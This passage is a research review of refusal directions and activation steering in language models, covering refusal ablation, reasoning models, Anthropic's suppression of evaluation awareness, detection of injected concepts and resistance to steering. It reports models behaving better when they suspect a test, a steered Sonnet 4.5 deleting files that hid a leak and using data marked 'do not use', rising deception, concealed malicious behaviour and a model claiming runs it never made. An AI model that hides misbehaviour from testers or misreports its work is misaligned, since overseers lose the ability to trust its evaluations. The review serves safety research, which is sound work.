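*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) follows OLMo 2 1B through its training stages. The model has public checkpoints for the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and the final version. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction had a negligible effect. All the later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablation already worked after supervised fine-tuning, but much less well than after preference training, even though the direction hardly changed between the two stages.

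Later training made refusal easier to remove in this model. Labunets doesn't attribute this to preference training itself, since the data also changed between stages. But a 1-billion-parameter model can give quite different ablation results depending on the checkpoint.

Labunets also investigated why refusal concentrates in one direction. For each harmful prompt, take its activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts, and put these differences in the rows of a matrix D. The stable rank measures how far the rows spread beyond one direction:

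stable rank = ‖D‖_F² / ‖D‖₂²

The numerator of the stable rank is the sum of the squared entries of D. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that a single direction can capture. If two prompts both give the row (3, 0), the stable rank is 18/18 = 1. If they give (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 18/9 = 2.

Labunets argues that when every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in the same direction, and that more varied openings should push them in more directions. To test this, Labunets fine-tuned the final OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different opening words. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so the starting refusal rates were similar. More varied openings raised the stable rank and made ablation less effective. The experiment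 is small, but it shows that the wording of refusals in the training data can affect how well a single direction controls refusal.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of safety training on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One copy of each model learned from example answers, a second learned from the same kind of examples with written reasoning before the answer, and a third learned through ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

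Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain examples and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning examples. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's length relative to the activations peaked between layers 22 and 30 after training with plain examples or ORPO. After training with reasoning examples, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

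A refusal signal spread over more layers wasn't necessarily harder to strengthen. In Gemma, steering towards refusal lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning and by 8 points after training on plain examples. Side effects depended heavily on the base model. After training on plain examples, steering with a multiplier of 10 reduced Llama's score on a set of exam questions from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's score stayed between 53% and 55% throughout.

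The comparison with ORPO is not completely controlled, because the other two methods shared 20,000 prompts while ORPO used a different set of 11,179. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model, so small differences in their results may be noise.

Some training methods meant to make a model more robust can concentrate refusal in a few directions in its activations or spread it across more of them. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that this method concentrated refusal in two main components more than ordinary safety fine-tuning did. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly ablating the refusal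 directions found so far and training the model to refuse without them. If this works, ablating one direction should not stop the model from refusing, whatever its size.

### Reasoning models

Ablation tends to be less reliable in reasoning models, whose written reasoning influences whether they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model produced five chains of thought per prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so refusal was not fully determined before the reasoning began.

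When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B might either refuse or comply with a prompt, the first sentence of its response often determined which it did. The researchers gave it different opening sentences for its response to a request about identity theft and scored 15 answers per opening from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The average was 0.98 after "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0 after "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

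A Qwen model trained with the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same openings. Both models probably learned the pattern from the teacher's text. GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually, but it was also explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, so its larger size may not explain the difference.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of steering from that of the written reasoning. They used the same DeepSeek-Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model towards compliance with a difference-in-means vector taken from the end of the prompt.

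| Steering | Written reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

Compliance is about as high as in ordinary chat models when the model rewrites its reasoning under steering. If the original reasoning stays in place, its arguments for refusing are still in the context when the model answers, so a test that steers only the final answer would underestimate the direction's effect. The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers did not test removing the reasoning without steering, so removal alone could account for some of the 70%.

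Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting refusals on 50 responses that they labelled by hand. Phrase matching recognized only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier recognized 84%. Many studies of small chat models rely on phrase matching, so their refusal rates may not be comparable with rates for reasoning models.

Probe readings also depend on where in the reasoning researchers take them. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In models that performed poorly on safety tests, the refusal score dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop. A monitor that stopped before those tokens could wrongly predict a refusal.

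### Which size differences training could explain

Differences in refusal are especially likely to come from training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 70% of harmful requests, and notes that differences in refusal between released models are hard to explain because their training data are undisclosed. Ali and colleagues suggest that chat training may have left little room for steering to increase refusals in Llama 2 models. A small model may give weak ablation results just because its refusal training differed from that of the larger model it is compared with.

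Models given the same safety training can still respond differently to steering. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied the same refusal training to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but adding refusal directions had the strongest effect in Llama and the weakest in Gemma. Architecture and pretraining must therefore matter too.

Post-training could also explain some differences in lens readings. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions' predictions tended to settle in later layers. Someone comparing a small base model with a large assistant could mistake this for an effect of size. They could make the same mistake if assistant reactions during the user's message are missing from a small base model, so the next step is to test its chat version.

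Anthropic found a workspace in a base model, so if GPT-2 turns out not to have one, its size, architecture or pretraining is a more likely cause than its lack of post-training. The trends from Haiku to Opus are harder to interpret. All the Claude models compared are post-trained, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about their training to show that they differ only in size.

The paired comparisons for refusal cover only models of up to 9 billion parameters. Only Anthropic's comparison includes a frontier model, and it covers J-lens readings but not refusal directions. It is therefore unknown whether post-training moves the refusal direction in a frontier model as it did in Llama-3.1-8B.

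## Steering the largest models, and whether they notice or resist

A capable model may recognize a safety test and behave well because of it, a problem that seldom arises with small models. Anthropic has therefore steered its production models to suppress their internal representation of being tested, then observed how they behave. The probe study of 15 open models showed only that activations on test prompts differ from those on ordinary prompts, whereas steering can show whether a model acts on that difference.

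### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes experiments with 14 vectors. Four are differences between activations on two opposed prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The other ten come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Labels for these ten include "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers steered against each vector at every token position.

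They used three sets of scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test and how often it misbehaved, with the older Sonnet 4 for comparison.

| Scenarios | Remarks on testing, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
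| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | n/a |

In the general temptation scenarios, every vector reduced the remarks about testing, but most either left the rate of misbehaviour unchanged or raised it to between 1% and 5%. In one scenario, the model could delete files showing that it had leaked company techniques to students. It normally refused emphatically, but when the researchers steered against a vector for being tested, it deleted the files without comment. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so an unstated suspicion of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. The researchers concede that steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

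As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features of the same length, which reduced the remarks less and never caused misbehaviour. This control is good evidence for the SAE vectors but weaker evidence for the four prompt-pair vectors, whose lengths varied and did not have to match the random ones. The researchers also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without ruining the text, so the 8–9% is the best result from a search. A typical vector had a much smaller effect.

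An earlier training checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 was easier to steer into misbehaviour than the final model, and some vectors raised its misbehaviour rate on the general temptations above Sonnet 4's. The two checkpoints are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic's researchers infer that later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on it suspecting a test.

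They then tried the vectors in longer conversations run by an auditing model, steering more gently to keep the text coherent. Several vectors increased misbehaviour much more than random features did. Sonnet mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In one case, it trained a model on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

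### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Steering reduced the model's statements about being tested more than its unspoken awareness of it.

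The increase is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model would help with misuse more often in real deployment than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it would run the same check in deployment. Anthropic reportedly found that the same treatment increased deception more in Opus 4.7, released that April, than in any earlier model.

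Ablating J-lens directions can have a similar effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed.

Anthropic has also steered with vectors for emotion concepts, which Sofroniew and colleagues at the company introduced in April 2026. The vectors come from contrasting activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering with positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and steering with negative ones made them less likely. Braun and colleagues' sentiment vectors changed the tone of summaries written by open models, but the effect on tone is a poor guide to how the same kind of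 vector affects an agent's actions.

In June 2026, Anthropic planned to steer a released model while customers were using it. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among several hidden safeguards that would make the model less useful for developing rival frontier models. After a hostile reaction, Anthropic dropped them within 48 hours and now visibly switches such requests to an older model, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The plan suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical at this scale, but it doesn't show how well steering worked.

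The newer cards offer more evidence from reading activations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, analyses internal states with a natural language autoencoder, a trained tool that describes an activation in sentences. In one example, an early version of the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", though it had run nothing. The tool described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. A lens that shows single words could hardly have expressed that description. The analysis doesn't include steering.

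The measured steering effects therefore cover models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, all from one company. They show transfer in the weakest of the three senses, that the procedure works on production models, and only for models released up to the spring of 2026.

### Noticing an injected concept

Most steering research assumes that the model doesn't know it is being steered. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this assumption on nine production Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a thought might be injected into its activations, injected the vector, and asked whether it detected anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected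 thought before writing the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text, and then named the concept correctly.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but the other models' success did not closely follow their general ability, so there is no clear trend with size.

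In most trials, the model failed to identify the injected concept. It often said it noticed nothing, sometimes even as the concept appeared in its answer. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 said it detected no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made the model incoherent.

To test whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. It detected no random vectors until they were about four times as long as the usual concept vectors, and then it detected only 9 in 100.

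*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into small open models made them more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and that this shift explained all of their apparent detection of injected thoughts. A researcher who asked the models only about injected thoughts would have wrongly concluded that they could notice them. The paper suggests that the problem may not arise in larger models, which fits Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1.

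Mid-size open models seem to notice steering more genuinely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran a similar test on 500 concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The table includes Opus 4.1 for comparison, though the steering layers and strengths differ.

| Model | Reports an injection | Reports and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | n/a | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 40–42% | n/a | 42% |
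| Gemma 3 27B, post-trained | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, post-trained, refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The base model reported injections as often when there were none as when there were, and Lindsey's base models did no better. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers published checkpoints from each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, its false alarm rate was still 11.5 percentage points higher than its correct detection rate. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its correct detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false alarm rate. The ability to notice injections therefore seems to depend on post-training.

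Ablating the refusal direction probably helps models notice injections because post-training teaches them to deny having thoughts. The ablation had similar effects in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so models far smaller than Claude have some ability to notice injections. The much larger Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma did, and a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain these differences.

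*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced how Gemma detects an injection. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. They switch off later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". One experiment is evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and steered with the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If detection only required a push along a single "yes" direction, two opposite pushes could not both succeed.

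### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

Models are better at noticing an injection than at naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. The concepts came from a list of 821, yet "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The models seem to register that something is unusual and then fall back on a common word. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

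Researchers also dispute whether noticing an injection amounts to self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. This dispute matters less for steering than for claims about introspection, because a model that only senses an irregularity could still behave differently. An experiment meant to hide a test from the model might give it a new reason to be suspicious.

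The J-lens version of the experiment tests whether the model can name an injected thought. When Anthropic's researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When the researchers then injected the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", into the user's message, the model named that word instead in most trials. This success rate can't be compared with Lindsey's 20%, because the model did not first have to notice the injection unaided.

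*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also shows which part of a concept vector the model can report. The researchers split ordinary concept vectors into two parts, a combination of 16 J-lens directions and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, but injecting it produced correct reports nearly as often as injecting a pure J-lens vector. Injecting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. A model may therefore name one steering vector but not another of the same length, depending on how much of each lies along J-lens directions.

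A model can also detect an injected concept without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied noticing them, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

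Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, 1.05 bits compared with 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong. Training can raise detection much further. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a Qwen2.5-32B model, fine-tuned to detect steering, that caught 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

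### Correcting a steered answer

A model could notice steering and still follow it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist it. They asked five chat models to explain practical and mathematical topics while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the steering still active, started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

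Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which makes the comparison fairer than a fixed multiplier would.

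The study by McKenzie and colleagues still includes only one model above 27 billion parameters. They also steered the 70B model at a relative depth of 0.41, leaving it 47 layers in which to recover, and the 8B model at 0.59, leaving it 13. The number of remaining layers alone can't explain the result, because Gemma-2-27B was steered at a relative depth of 0.48 and hardly ever recovered. The researchers say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

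The restarts don't require the model to sense the steering, because reading the off-topic text was enough to prompt them. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the 70B model the beginning of one of these off-topic answers, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

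It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. Under continued steering, its text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. The score was 30.4 when the researchers gave it an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length to continue, and 8.7 without a passage. An explicit correction may just be a stronger reminder of the topic, or it may engage other internal mechanisms. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas ablating random features did not reduce them.

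Prompting had a larger effect. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised successful restarts in the 70B model to 14.8%, and it generally helped larger models more. Fine-tuning the 8B model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

A 3.8% correction rate is a small nuisance for someone using steering. Reasoning models have more chances to correct themselves because they write more before answering, but writing more doesn't always help them do so. In Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, steering worked best when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering. McKenzie and colleagues left steering towards harmful content or honesty for later work, so we don't know whether a model would resist more when its values are at stake.

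They consider their result consistent with the decline of steering in Llama 2. However, the Llama 2 study scored only a single answer letter, which gave the models no chance to restart. A silent form of resistance would explain the decline better. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards the natural region it came from, and that steering works by pushing it into a different region. Sonnet 4.5's response to blended country names looks similar, since it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The proposal would explain why weak steering does nothing, but it doesn't by itself predict that larger models resist more.

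### The forecast that steering will fail

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, predicts that the largest models will resist steering. Steering has to be strong enough that the model can't recover from it, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. The author argues that this usable range will shrink, and may vanish, as models get better at recovering. The author points out that evaluation awareness grew from a curiosity into a serious problem for testers in a year and a half, and thinks resistance to steering could develop as quickly.

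The post includes a test on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The author asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered the models towards "owl", using the difference between their activations on "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. Small models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, showed the same trend.

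This is weak evidence for a general failure, because each vector came from a single pair of words and the coding test had only five questions. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a false fact unusually hard to impose. Braun and colleagues, whose models included Gemma 3, found that larger models were easier to steer toward a given tone or topic in a summary. One commenter reports using a different method to steer Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and seeing no clear limit with size.

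The Claude results also count against an early failure of steering. Sonnet 4.5 is a production model, and steering it with simple differences between two prompts reduced its remarks about being tested. The post's author accepts that SAE features seem to work on the best Claude models, and suggests that a vague judgement such as "this is a test" may be easier to change than a well-known fact.

Other commenters argue that simply adding a steering vector may push a large model's activations into regions they don't normally occupy, and that methods which follow the natural shape of the activations could keep working for longer. The author welcomes better methods but cautions that a safety measure that relied on them would work only as long as researchers kept finding new ones.
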